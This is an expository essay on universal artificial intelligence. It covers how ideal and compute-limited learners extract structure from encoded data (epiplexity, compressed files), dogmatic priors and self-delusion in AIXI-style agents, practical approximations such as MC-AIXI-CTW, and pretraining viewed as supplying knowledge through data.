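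The score also gives the time needed to find the program. Suppose a learner has a compressed file and its pixels, and wants a program that turns the file into the pixels. Levin's search method runs all programs side by side, and each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time. A program with a score of 1,030 therefore finishes after about 2^1,030 (10^310) steps in total. A computer that had performed 10^18 steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 2^118 steps. That is enough to find a decoder of about 88 bits that runs for a billion steps, and using a billion such computers would increase the decoder's possible length by only 30 bits.

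Nearly all of this work goes into finding the decoder. A computer that already has the decoder needs to run only the billion steps, which take about a second.

Real learners, however, don't search blindly. Suppose the decoder consists of 50 parts of 20 bits each, and each correct part improves the predictions a little. The learner can then find the parts one at a time, in at most 50 × 2^20 trials, or about 52 million. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, relies on small improvements of this kind. So whether a network can learn an encoding probably depends more on whether a partly correct decoder improves the predictions than on the decoder's length.

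### An encrypted picture

Encryption is the extreme case, because a good cipher makes a partly correct key useless. To encrypt the picture whose compressed file has a million bits, one common kind of cipher expands a 256-bit key into a million random-looking bits and flips each bit of the file that lines up with a 1. Anyone with the key can recover the picture in milliseconds, but without it there are 2^256 keys to try, or about 10^77.

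Encrypting the file barely affects the ideal learner's predictions. If the cipher takes 5,000 bits to describe, the upper bound on the learner's log loss on the pixels rises from about 100,000 bits to about 105,000, because its mixture already contains a program with the right key. A learner with limited computation predicts the pixels no better than if it had never received the encrypted file.

The key therefore helps the limited learner far more than the ideal one. Suppose both already have the cipher and the picture decoder. Without the key, the ideal learner loses at most about 256 bits on the pixels, so the key can't save it more than that. The limited learner loses about a million bits without the key and almost none with it.

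Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed of k bits into n bits that no fast algorithm can distinguish from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. An algorithm is fast here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Even the best fast predictor therefore incurs a loss of nearly n bits on the output. Yet the output's Kolmogorov complexity is at most about k bits, and its Levin complexity is also low, because the generator produces it quickly from the seed. The theorem assumes that secure generators exist, which nobody has proved, although modern cryptography relies on it.

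Present networks can break weaker schemes. *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that GPT-4 correctly decrypts a substantial fraction of simple classical ciphers, such as those that shift every letter by a fixed amount. An old type of random number generator multiplies the last number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder after division by a modulus m. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025), transformers learned to predict such generators with moduli up to 2^32. A follow-up on a harder family of generators, *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025), found that the length of sequence a network must see to reach 90 percent accuracy grows as the square root of m. If this continues, a modulus 20 bits longer requires a sequence about 1,000 times as long.

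### Separating structure from apparent noise

Whether data look like noise thus depends on who is looking. Finzi and colleagues build this into a measure they call epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. Let X be the data, usually a whole dataset, and let T be a limit on running time. Among all programs that assign probabilities to X within this limit, let P* be the one that minimises

length(P) + E[log 1/P(X)]

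where E is the average over the process that produces the data. The first term is the length of the model, and the second is its expected log loss. The epiplexity of X is the length of P*, and its time-bounded entropy is the loss that remains when P* makes the predictions. Epiplexity measures the structure that a learner with this much time can usefully extract, while the entropy measures what still looks random to it.

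Suppose there are only three candidate programs for a million bits of data:

| Program | Running time | Length (bits) | Log loss (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the data as coin flips | seconds | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Uses some regularities | an hour | 50,000 | 700,000 | 750,000 |
| Simulates the source | a century | 40,000 | 300,000 | 340,000 |

A learner with one minute of computing time must treat the data as noise, and the epiplexity is 100 bits. With a day, the epiplexity is 50,000 bits and the entropy is 700,000 bits. With two centuries, the epiplexity is 40,000 bits. Real coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity at any time limit. An encrypted file looks the same to a limited learner without the key.

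Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate these quantities by training neural networks. Their simpler method adds up how far the loss is above its final value at each step of training. This sum is small if the loss never falls, as with random data, or falls almost at once, as with very simple data. A stricter method, in which one network learns from another's outputs, usually gives estimates several times smaller but ranks datasets similarly. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither method gives a signal that takes little compute and that a network could be trained on directly, so for now epiplexity is mainly useful for comparing datasets.

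Their first experiments use rows of 64 cells, each on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The network is given a random starting row and has to predict the row after 48 steps. It quickly learned the periodic patterns that rule 15 produces. With rule 30 it made no progress, so the data had maximal entropy and no epiplexity. With rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly, which indicates a lot of learnable structure. All three rules are equally short and about equally easy for an ideal learner.

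In another experiment, a small-scale version of the missing-key problem, Finzi and colleagues applied rule 30 for only four steps to 32 cells and hid h of the starting cells from the network. The network learned to predict as well as the missing information allows, but the computation this took grew exponentially with h, as it would if the network were testing all 2^h possibilities for the hidden cells.

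### The effect of order

The order of two pieces of data hardly matters to the ideal learner, because the chain rule gives nearly the same total information in either order. Finzi and colleagues prove that order does matter to learners with limited computation if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For example, a learner that sees two large primes can predict their product by multiplying them, but a learner that sees the product first has to factor it to predict the primes.

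Finzi and colleagues tested a milder case with records of chess games. One network read the moves and then the final position, which it could work out from the moves. Another read the final position first and then had to predict the moves that led to it. The data in this harder order had higher entropy and higher epiplexity, although the difference disappeared when the networks had little computation. After further training on two new tasks, the networks did equally well at chess puzzles, but the one that had read positions first was considerably more accurate at judging which side was ahead. Making a prefix harder to predict can therefore make it more useful, though the researchers stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure is relevant to a given task.

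This also affects the choice between a prefix and a free input. The two are nearly equivalent when the chain rule holds, but a designer of a learner with limited computation can't assume they are.

Limited learners also benefit from knowledge that an ideal learner could work out for itself. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess from the rules and games against itself. The rules and training procedure are short to describe, but the trained network takes up megabytes. An ideal learner that has the rules gains almost nothing from an opening book computed from them, but a limited learner without the book may have to repeat years of computation.

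### Training networks on image and sound files

Ordinary file formats lie between plain numbers and encryption. In *Bytes Are All You Need*, Horton, Mehta and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer called ByteFormer to sort photographs into 1,000 categories directly from the bytes of their files. They trained a separate network for each format.

| Input | Average bytes per image | Accuracy |
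|---|---|---|
| TIFF, uncompressed | 150,668 | 77.3% |
| Raw pixel bytes, colours of each pixel together | 150,528 | 77.1% |
| Raw pixel bytes, one colour after another | 150,528 | 74.7% |
| PNG, without its optional compression | 150,864 | 74.9% |
| JPEG, highest quality | 48,564 | 65.9% |

A standard vision transformer given decoded pixels reached 74.4 percent in their implementation, but it did less computation per image, so the comparison between file formats is more informative. JPEG files at the highest quality contain nearly the same picture as TIFF files, yet accuracy on them was 11 points lower.

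Horton and colleagues attribute this to how JPEG stores numbers. In an uncompressed file, a byte with the value 255 always stands for a bright spot in one colour. JPEG describes small blocks of the picture as sums of wave patterns and stores the amounts in a Huffman code, which gives common values shorter codes. These codes can start or end in the middle of a byte, so the meaning of a byte depends on its neighbours. ByteFormer still learned much of this structure. Shuffling all the bytes reduced one version's accuracy on JPEG from 60.8 percent to 3.1 percent, while reversing the whole file made no difference.

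ByteFormer could do without a decoder once trained, but its training relied on ordinary decoders. Horton and colleagues decoded each file, cropped or otherwise altered the picture, and encoded it again, because this kind of augmentation improved accuracy.

The same design recognised spoken words with 95.8 percent accuracy from uncompressed sound files and at most 89.2 percent from MP3 files. In *Transformers from Compressed Representations*, Leon Alcazar, Soldan and colleagues (2025) made compressed sound easier to learn by splitting each MP3 file into the format's own frames, which each cover about 35 milliseconds. A small network summarises each frame, and a second reads the summaries. On a test with 35 spoken words, this method was 91.2 percent accurate, compared with 92.6 percent for a transformer that received a picture of the decoded sound's frequencies.

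Without the frames, a plain transformer reading bytes reached only 7.8 percent. That comparison is unfair, because whole clips didn't fit into memory and the transformer received only 0.41 seconds of each. But the method's success does depend on the designers' knowledge of where MP3 frames begin. JPEG doesn't mark its blocks as clearly, so the method had to guess their boundaries. It reached 95.8 percent on handwritten digits, a very easy task. Leon Alcazar and colleagues report that the earlier system in *Compressed-Language Models for Understanding Compressed File Formats* (2024) reached 97 percent by attending to every byte, with 15 times as many weights.

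Much larger networks can also write JPEG files. In *Jpeg-LM*, Han, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2024) trained a standard language model with 7 billion weights, unmodified for images, on 23 million pictures stored as JPEG files. They gave it the first part of a file, let it write the rest, and measured the statistical distance between the finished pictures and real ones, where lower is better. With half of each picture given, the model scored 123, against 173 for a model of the same size that used a learned picture code. With three quarters given, the scores were 34 and 72. The JPEG model produced hardly any corrupted blocks, so it had learned the format's rules well enough to follow them for thousands of symbols.

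Han and colleagues made the format easier for the model by using the same fixed Huffman tables for every picture, removing the headers and merging frequent byte combinations into single symbols. Ordinary software decoded the model's files, so the model never had to produce pixels. The experiment therefore shows that a large network can learn the regularities of pictures in compressed form, but not that it can decode them.

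Image generators still usually produce learned codes, which a dedicated decoder turns into pixels, rather than standard file formats (*PixelBench*, 2026). Finzi and colleagues found that such a code considerably raises the epiplexity of image data, probably because it lets the network concentrate on larger structures. In *Elucidating the design space of language models for image generation*, Liu, Hao and colleagues (2025) got close to the best results with language models that had no special design for images, provided that they chose the code well, which moved some of the knowledge about pictures from the network into its input.

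### Text as bytes and as compressed bits

Text stored in the usual way is much easier to learn from, because the same letter always has the same bytes. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) comes close to a practical version of an ideal predictor reading a prefix. Its model trained only on artificial data and then received Wikipedia articles in six languages as raw bytes. Its loss started at chance, 8 bits per byte, and fell to between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language, after a million bytes of context.

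*Byte Language Models* (2026) finds, however, that the standard training recipe works less well on bytes than on subwords, the word fragments that most language models read. Its models therefore also receive learned descriptions of short byte combinations, which restore some of the grouping that subwords provide.

*Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) trained language models on text strongly compressed with arithmetic coding. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. Each character narrows the interval to a piece whose size is proportional to the character's probability, as estimated by a smaller language model. The compressed file records a number inside the final piece. A decoder has to track the interval precisely, and a single error can spoil everything after it.

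Models with up to 2 billion weights learned nothing and gave every symbol the same probability. The same happened when the researchers replaced the small language model with fixed frequencies for the 256 possible bytes. The decoder is then a short algorithm and a table of about 3,600 bits, so it would add a few thousand bits to the ideal learner's loss.

In a more direct test, a model received compressed text, which contained all the information in the original, and had to write out the original. It predicted 76.98 percent of the bytes correctly. A model given only the preceding words predicted 76.86 percent correctly, so the first model made practically no use of the compressed text.

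Restarting the coder after every 16 bits made the compressed text learnable. An error could then spoil only a few characters, and accuracy on the same test rose to 95.3 percent. The best model trained on this text had a loss of 0.94 bits per byte, which was better than models trained on raw bytes but worse than a model of the same size trained on subwords, at 0.87. With 128 bits between restarts, the models again learned almost nothing. Models could learn from files compressed with gzip, a common, weaker compressor, but they did worse than the small model trained on plain text.

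The researchers doubt that larger models would suddenly learn the original arithmetic code, because they saw no sign that the loss improved with model size. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) avoids the problem by using compressed text for only part of training, so the finished model can work with raw bytes.

### Giving the learner a decoder

A designer can supply a JPEG decoder along with the file, so the learner doesn't have to discover one. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an AI program that can use the command line of the computer it runs on. Such a program could open a gzip file with gzcat, a standard unpacking tool. If a million programs are installed, there are a million candidate decoders instead of 2^1,000, and the first few bytes of a file usually identify the right one.

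Finzi and colleagues' definitions allow for this, because P* can receive a string, such as a decoder or a key, as an input whose length isn't counted. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a program that simulates market crises. A learner that sees only the simulated prices has to discover how falling prices force investors to sell. If it also has the simulator's code and enough computation to run it, there may be almost nothing left to learn.

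This reply solves the problem for ordinary formats, but accepting it means dropping the claim that knowledge in any digital form will do. Someone had to write the decoder, and the learner uses it without having learned it from data, which those who favour built-in knowledge can fairly count as a point for their side. The concession is small, because a picture decoder contains a lot of information about a file format and little about what pictures show. The decoder can also be stored on the disk with the files, so the learner itself stays general, whereas a convolution is part of the network and affects everything it learns.

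A decoder also leaves the learner with much to learn. After decoding the file, the learner has 24 million bits of pixels and still has to find out that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. Convolution reduces the number of examples the learner needs by the same amount, whether or not the pixels were encoded.

Other tools do far more than unpack files. A learner with a chess engine on its disk could play well without learning anything about chess. But the engine is a specialised program full of human knowledge, which is what critics of AIXI wanted to build in.

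## Whether observations can correct an agent that chooses its actions

The guarantees for predictors don't carry over to an agent that chooses its actions, because it may never take the action that would expose a mistaken belief. For example, a chess engine on the disk helps the agent only if it chooses to run the engine.

### A prior that holds an agent to one policy

Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter show how bad this can get in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, where they construct what they call a dogmatic prior. Take an ordinary universal mixture ξ and any policy π that a program can compute, such as always pressing the left of two buttons. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, ν gives a reward of 0 in every cycle for ever. The new prior mixes the two:

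ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ

Here ε is a small positive number. Every computable environment has some weight in ξ and therefore some weight in ξ′, so ξ′ is also a universal mixture. (The theory allows the weights to sum to less than one.)

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every percept the same probability. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the ratio of their weights at 1 to ε, however long the history becomes. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let V be the average reward per cycle that the agent expects from following π. This is the same under ν and ξ. Departing from π earns nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so the agent expects at most

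ε / (1 + ε)

from it, which is less than ε. As long as V is greater than ε, following π is the only optimal choice.

Suppose the left button gives 0.3 points per cycle, the right button would give 1, and ε is 0.01. The agent assigns ν a probability of about 99 percent. It expects 0.3 points per cycle from the left button and at most 0.0099 from the right one, so it presses left. These figures are the same after a million presses, so the agent loses 0.7 points per cycle for the rest of its lifetime. It would try the right button only if it expected less than about 0.01 points per cycle from the left one.

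The same prior would do little harm to a predictor. ξ′ gives any sequence of percepts at least 0.005 times the probability that ξ gives it, whatever the actions, so the total log loss rises by at most 7.6 bits. Results like this, which put a constant bound on the effect of changing the reference machine, are called invariance theorems. Leike and Hutter conclude that no such theorem can hold for AIXI, because a change that adds only a few bits to a predictor's loss can deprive an agent of nearly all its reward.

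Requiring a "natural" reference machine, one with short interpreters to and from other such machines, doesn't obviously rule out the dogmatic machine. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine can run the ordinary machine's programs with 7 extra bits. The interpreter that lets the ordinary machine run the dogmatic machine's programs has to contain π and ε, but it is also short if π is as simple as "always press left".

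Depending on its prior, AIXI can end up with almost any behaviour. In a game that pays one point for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can hold it to a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some universal prior makes that policy nearly optimal. Leike and Hutter therefore call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence, since its optimality depends on the universal Turing machine that defines its prior. Their construction also works for other Bayesian agents whose prior weights can be set freely. An important exception is an agent that considers only a class of simple environments where it can recover from any mistake, and that plans over an ever longer horizon.

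One remedy is to make the agent explore even when this goes against its own plan. BayesExp, an agent proposed by Tor Lattimore, explores in bursts, and the average gap between its expected reward and the best achievable one shrinks to zero in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. But BayesExp must take actions that it expects to be dangerous or to greatly reduce its reward. If the right button really is fatal, exploring kills the agent, whereas the dogmatic agent survives. An agent can even satisfy the guarantee by walking into a trap where its actions no longer affect its reward, because every action is then optimal.

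### Supplying the missing experience

Defenders of AIXI reply that a designer can correct the agent without making it explore. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, and Leike and Hutter cite a theorem that its estimate of its policy's value converges to the true value. The false belief about the right button persists only because AIXI lacks the relevant data, which a designer can write into the history. On this view, the dogmatic prior is just a prior that contains strange knowledge, and refusing to explore is a reasonable response to it.

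In the button example, the reply works with a single recorded cycle. If the history contains a press of the right button followed by a reward of 1, ν is ruled out because it assigned that reward zero probability. The agent then plans with ξ alone.

However, the history has to contain the forbidden action. If π is "always repeat the filler action", a prefix written with filler actions follows π throughout, so ν gives it the same probability as ξ does. A designer could supply a reliable encyclopedia this way, including a page explaining that the right button is safe, and the odds would remain 100 to 1 in favour of ν, because the page is equally likely under both hypotheses.

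A history that includes the forbidden action can still fail to correct the prior. Let ν_n be an environment that follows ξ for the first n cycles, whatever the agent does, and punishes departures from π only after that. Then ν_n and ξ assign the same probability to every history of n cycles. From cycle n + 1, Leike and Hutter's argument applies just as it did from cycle 1. So for every finite history there is a universal prior that the history can't correct.

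Whoever builds that prior has to know n in advance, so a designer who can choose the length of the history has an advantage. If the dogmatic half of the prior is spread over all possible starting dates, date n can get a share of 1/((n+1)(n+2)), since these shares sum to one. A history of N cycles that keeps departing from π until its end, without punishment, then rules out every date before N and leaves the punishing environments with 1/(N+1) of their original weight. With ε at 0.01, these environments start with 100 times the weight of ξ. The weights are equal after 99 cycles, and after 9,999 cycles ξ has 100 times the weight of the punishing environments.

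An ordinary prior gives these environments little weight, since a program for ν_n must contain both π and n. The prior also includes environments that *reward* departures from π after cycle n, and these are about as simple, so the agent has no obvious reason to expect more loss than gain from a departure. A marker at the end of the prefix, which protects a predictor from an irrelevant prefix, makes both kinds of environment simpler, because a program can specify "after the marker" more briefly than a large n.

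The reply is therefore right about any false belief that the supplied history contradicts. But no history can show that the world will go on in the same way once the agent takes over choosing the actions, so that assumption has to come from the prior.

### Recorded actions and chosen actions

Designers would often like to use a log of someone else's behaviour, such as a driver's or a doctor's, as the supplied history. This creates a different problem, which *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates with two boxes. One box contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens that box. The log records which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

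A model trained on this log predicts the expert well. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once it sees the expert's choice, it correctly predicts a prize. Now suppose the model has to act in the expert's place. It picks box 1 at random, treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, and concludes that the prize must be in box 1:

P(prize in 1 | box 1 opened) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

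The agent would be equally certain about box 2 if it had picked that one. The true probability is one half, because a random choice carries no information about the prize. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

To avoid it, the model has to treat its own action as an intervention, which means updating on the action's results but not on the fact that it chose the action. In the formula, the factors 1 and 0 are the probabilities that the expert would open box 1 in each case. When the model chose the action itself, those factors are left out of the formula, and the probability stays at one half. The model can sample a guess about the hidden facts from its current beliefs, act as the expert would if the guess were true, then update on what happens. This method, called Thompson sampling, converges to the expert's policy under broad conditions.

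The same mistake affects systems that pick actions by conditioning a model of logged behaviour on a high score. Choosing that score is itself an action, so conditioning on it gives the model false information about the hidden facts.

AIXI avoids self-delusion because its environment programs receive actions as inputs and never predict them. But this creates the opposite risk when a designer puts the expert's choices into the action slots of the history, because AIXI then treats them as interventions too. After 20 recorded games that all ended with a prize, the record has a probability of 2^(-20), or about one in a million, under the hypothesis that a coin toss places the prize in advance. It has a probability of 1 under the hypothesis that the prize is always in whichever box is opened. AIXI will therefore expect a prize from any box it opens. Statisticians call this confounding, and Ortega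 and colleagues distinguish it from the self-delusions they study.

The first frog would correct the agent in this game, but some mistakes are more serious. If a doctor gives a strong drug mainly to patients who look very ill, and the log leaves out how they looked, the drug will seem to make people worse. An agent that learned from this log might never prescribe it. Recorded chess games are safer to learn from because both players see the whole board, so the observations can include everything the recorded player could see. Ortega and colleagues likewise find that the distinction between evidence and intervention stops mattering when the observations reveal the hidden facts.

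A designer can avoid confounding by recording the expert's choices as observations and putting a filler action in every action slot. The agent must then learn which of its own actions correspond to the expert's. And because the history never departs from the filler action, it can't correct a dogmatic prior. Random actions in the action slots avoid confounding because they don't depend on anything hidden, which is why medical trials assign treatments at random. They can also correct a dogmatic prior, because they include things no expert would try. But collecting random actions on a road or in a hospital can be too dangerous.

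The log alone doesn't show which treatment of the actions is correct. Suppose someone fills the boxes after the choice and always puts the prize in the chosen box. The records would look the same as the expert's, but any player who opens box 1 would find the prize there. Ortega and colleagues stress that working out the effect of an intervention requires knowledge of what causes what. Passive observations can't supply this kind of prior knowledge, however many there are. They also show that a designer can teach a model the difference during training by using separate error signals for data it should treat as evidence and for actions it should treat as interventions.

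### Predicting actions and percepts together

The universal distribution can also be applied to the whole history as one sequence, without separating actions from percepts. This might seem simpler, since a designer could then supply any log without deciding which parts are actions and which are percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study an agent of this kind, which they call joint AIXI, for a different reason. A real machine is part of the world it acts in, so the laws that produce its percepts should also explain its actions.

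In joint AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight when it predicts the agent's action well. Choosing an action therefore changes the agent's beliefs about the world before it observes the result, which is how the self-delusion arises in the game with the boxes. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a form of evidential decision theory, in which an agent judges an action partly by what the action would be evidence for.

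Joint AIXI's predictions can also fail in a trivial environment. Suppose each percept is a single bit that copies the action just taken. Ordinary AIXI has a short program for this, so its total loss is bounded whatever the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of actions, the joint version never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will be a copy, and the probability it gives to the whole run of copies falls to zero. This happens because the copying rule determines only the percepts, which are half the sequence, while the universal distribution also has to predict the actions, which an adversary chooses.

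These sequences are not computable, and joint AIXI might never produce one itself, so nobody knows how it would behave in reasonable environments. The universal distribution leaves some probability for the sequence ending. If the probabilities of the next symbol are rescaled to sum to one, the agent eventually learns any deterministic environment, even with adversarial actions, but whether it also learns environments with randomness is an open question. Wyeth and Hutter take these difficulties as support for Hutter's original decision to treat actions as inputs. Reflective AIXI, a more elaborate agent, avoids the difficulties by using a larger set of hypotheses that includes its own way of choosing actions.

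### An approximation that plays simple games

All these agents have unlimited computation. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) introduces MC-AIXI-CTW, the first version of AIXI that runs on an ordinary computer. It uses a much smaller set of models, called prediction suffix trees, instead of the set of all programs, and it samples possible futures instead of doing the full backward calculation.

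A suffix tree predicts the next bit from the last few bits of the history. A small one might have three cases: the last bit was 1, the last two bits were 10, or the last two bits were 00. Each case has its own probability for the next bit, which the agent learns by counting. After a zeros and b ones in a given case, the probability of another one is

(b + ½) / (a + b + 1)

The prior gives less weight to trees whose shapes take more bits to describe, imitating the universal prior. There are on the order of 2^(2^D) trees that use at most the last D bits as context, but a method called context tree weighting computes the exact average over all of them in time proportional to D. As in AIXI, the model uses the agent's actions as context but doesn't predict them.

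Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small games without telling it the rules. The table shows how much experience it had before it played optimally or nearly optimally.

| Game | Cycles of experience |
|---|---|
| Maze with cheese, where different places can look the same | 2,500 |
| Corridor of four cells that all look the same | 5,000 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a slightly predictable opponent | 10,000 |
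| 4 by 4 grid with no useful observations | 25,000 |
| Two doors, one hiding a tiger, with unreliable sounds as clues | 25,000 |
| The same, but the agent must stand up before opening a door | 50,000 |
| Tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 |
| Kuhn poker, a game with three cards | 5,000,000 |

Half a million cycles is a lot for tic-tac-toe, whose rules take a few lines of code. The agent used some of those cycles to learn that it loses three points for moving onto an occupied square. Kuhn poker probably took so long because the agent can gain at most 1/18 of a chip per round on average against this opponent, which is hard to detect among wins and losses of one or two chips.

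The agent also played a version of Pac-Man in which it could sense only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

Planning alone should make an agent explore, as it does AIXI, but the agent built by Veness and colleagues could plan only 2 to 12 cycles ahead. That is often too short for the benefit of new information to outweigh the reward given up to get it, so they made the agent act at random much of the time while it was learning. Their settings imply that it still chose about 61 percent of its tic-tac-toe moves at random after 500,000 cycles, although they turned this off when they measured its play. Forced exploration like this would also overcome a dogmatic prior, and it is harmless in games where no move is fatal.

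The small set of models severely limits what a prefix can do. In these tests, the trees used only the most recent 32 to 96 bits of history. In tic-tac-toe, the limit was about 64 bits, or less than three cycles, so a rule book supplied before the first game would soon fall outside it. The agent would keep only its counts of which bit followed which short pattern, and the patterns in a rule book have little to do with those in the game. Recorded games in the agent's own encoding would be useful, because they add to the same counts as its own experience. Veness and colleagues accept that the agent could not realistically cope with real images or sound.

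What an agent's models assume also affects how it explores. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, compared agents in a maze on a 10 by 10 grid, where one tile gave 100 points with probability 3/4 and each step lost a point. One agent's models assumed that there was exactly one such tile. Another's treated each tile as independent of the others. The second agent, which had less prior knowledge, scored lower over 200 cycles. It kept exploring even after finding the rewarding tile, because finding it gave no information about the other tiles. Agents that sought unpredictable percepts scored higher than a reward-seeking agent with the same models, and Aslanides found no good explanation for this.

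### Adding hypotheses while the agent runs

A designer could give MC-AIXI-CTW more experience, but this helps only if one of its models is nearly right. For a mixture over a fixed set of models, the expected total squared error is at most

the smallest value, over all models ρ in the set, of ln(1/w_ρ) + D(μ‖ρ)

where w_ρ is the model's prior weight and D(μ‖ρ) is the log loss, in natural units, that it is expected to suffer beyond that of the true environment μ. For AIXI, the second term is zero for some model, because the set includes every computable environment. If every model in the set is slightly wrong and loses an extra 0.01 per cycle, the second term grows for ever. More data then lead the agent to the least bad model and leave it there. An agent that remembers 96 bits, for example, can't learn a rule that depends on something 200 bits ago.

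*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) describes an agent that a human expert can add models to while it is running. The expert supplies predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about the history, such as whether the infection rate in some group is above a certain level. The agent builds trees that branch on the answers instead of on the most recent bits, and averages over the trees as before. It learns from data which questions matter and what follows from the answers, so the expert doesn't have to know either.

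A new model has made no predictions yet, so Yang-Zhao and colleagues set its starting weight as if it had predicted as well so far as the agent's whole mixture. Suppose the agent began with two models of equal weight, and they have since lost 98 and 110 bits in predicting the rewards. The mixture has then lost about 99 bits. The new model enters with a weight of 2^(-99), half that of the better old model. If it predicts better than that model by 0.1 bits per cycle, it catches up after 10 cycles. If it had taken over the weight of the worse model instead, it would have needed 120 cycles.

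The guarantee compares the agent with the best sequence of supplied models, which may change only when a new model arrives. Over any number of cycles, the total squared difference between the future reward the agent predicts and the reward this sequence predicts is, on average, at most

4 k H³ r² ln m

where k is the number of changes in the sequence, H is how many cycles ahead the agent plans, r is the largest possible reward and m is the number of models supplied so far. With 5 changes, 20 models, a horizon of 4 and rewards up to 1, the limit is about 3,800. The average squared difference is therefore sure to be below 1 only after about 3,800 cycles. The theorem also calculates this average as if the best supplied models were the true environment. If the expert never asks the right question, the guarantee has nothing to offer.

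In the largest experiment, the agent had to control an epidemic in a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 contacts. It saw test results for some people. In each cycle, it could do nothing, vaccinate a fifth of the population, or quarantine the people most central to the network. It lost points for positive tests and for its actions, and gained two points per person if the epidemic ended.

The researchers wrote a set of informative predicates and a set of uninformative ones in advance, and no human expert took part while the agent ran. Every 4,000 cycles, they replaced the lowest-weighted model with a new one. The share of informative predicates started at 5 percent and rose with each new model. The agent made no progress at first, then improved as useful predicates arrived. It did far better than two older methods that could use the same informative predicates but examined them one at a time.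 It also improved faster than a version in which each new model took over the weight of the one it replaced.

The slow start suggests that experience alone wasn't enough, but the experiment doesn't prove this, because no agent kept its original models throughout. Longer experience, as well as better questions, may have contributed to the agent's later success. In rock-paper-scissors, where an agent needs only two predicates, one of the older methods found them quickly and played more steadily.

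Yang-Zhao and colleagues describe "the transfer of a huge burden of learning to the human expert" as a key limitation of their approach. In the epidemic example, someone had to realise that infection rates, their rate of change and the recent use of each action might matter. An unlimited agent would find such predicates by itself. The researchers suggest having a program propose predicates for the expert to choose from. This would reduce the expert's work, but the agent would still be limited to predicates that the program or the expert supplies.

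## Pretraining as a practical way to supply knowledge through data

In the epidemic experiment, someone had to think of useful questions for the agent to ask. Pretraining replaces this expert with a large body of data. A model first trains on text, images or recordings that needn't have any particular connection to the task it is later given. The designer doesn't have to know which parts of the data will matter. But the model may need an enormous amount of data, and it still needs some way to generalise from it.

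### From a prefix to trained weights

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining adjusts its weights θ to reduce the total log loss on the training text y.

The ideal predictor reads y as a prefix and then gives new data x the probability M(x|y). The pretrained model gives x the probability P_θ(x), where θ depends on y. Both can use y to improve their predictions of x. Web text contains captions, translations and answered questions, so it supplies connections between kinds of data that would be missing from an encyclopedia alone.

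The main difference is that the ideal predictor keeps all of y, while the model keeps only its weights. A model with 10 billion weights of 16 bits each can store at most 160 billion bits. A training text of 10 trillion tokens, at 16 bits each, is 1,000 times too large to fit, and still 250 times too large if compressed to a quarter of its size. The model therefore has to drop most details that don't help it predict other text. It has probably lost a price list that appeared once in training, but it can use every line of the same list if it appears in the prompt, the text the model receives when someone uses it.

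Training also uses the text inefficiently. The ideal predictor learns almost nothing from a second copy of y, but networks do learn from second and third copies. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as the same amount of new text, so a single pass evidently leaves much of the text's information unused.

Networks can also lose what they have learned, whereas exact conditioning gives old evidence as much weight as new evidence. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) trained models on computer code or artificial sequences for the first 5 percent of the computation and on ordinary text after that. The models' loss on the early material began to rise as soon as the text started. When the same material instead made up 5 percent of every batch, the models kept improving on it.

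### Learning within a prompt

A pretrained model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although its weights no longer change. The coin with an unknown bias shows why this might resemble Bayesian inference. Suppose a model trains on millions of short sequences of flips, each from a different coin, with every bias between 0 and 1 equally common. After seven heads and three tails, it gets the lowest average loss by giving heads a probability of 8/12. Bayes' rule gives the same answer when the prior is the uniform distribution of biases in the training data and the evidence is the ten flips in the prompt.

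The model in *Learning to Learn a Language* learns from text in this way. Each of its training sequences comes from a new artificial language, a small program with random connections, functions and noise. The model receives only the tokens, so the prediction with the lowest expected loss is a Bayesian mixture over all the languages.

Only a perfectly trained model would predict exactly like the mixture. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tested how close real networks come by training them on bits from random suffix trees, for which context tree weighting gives the exact Bayesian prediction. On new sequences of 256 bits, the length used in training, the largest transformers matched that prediction, as did the largest LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory. On sequences of 1,024 bits, the LSTMs still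 predicted well but the transformers failed. Bayes' rule works at any length, so the transformers had learned to imitate it only under their training conditions.

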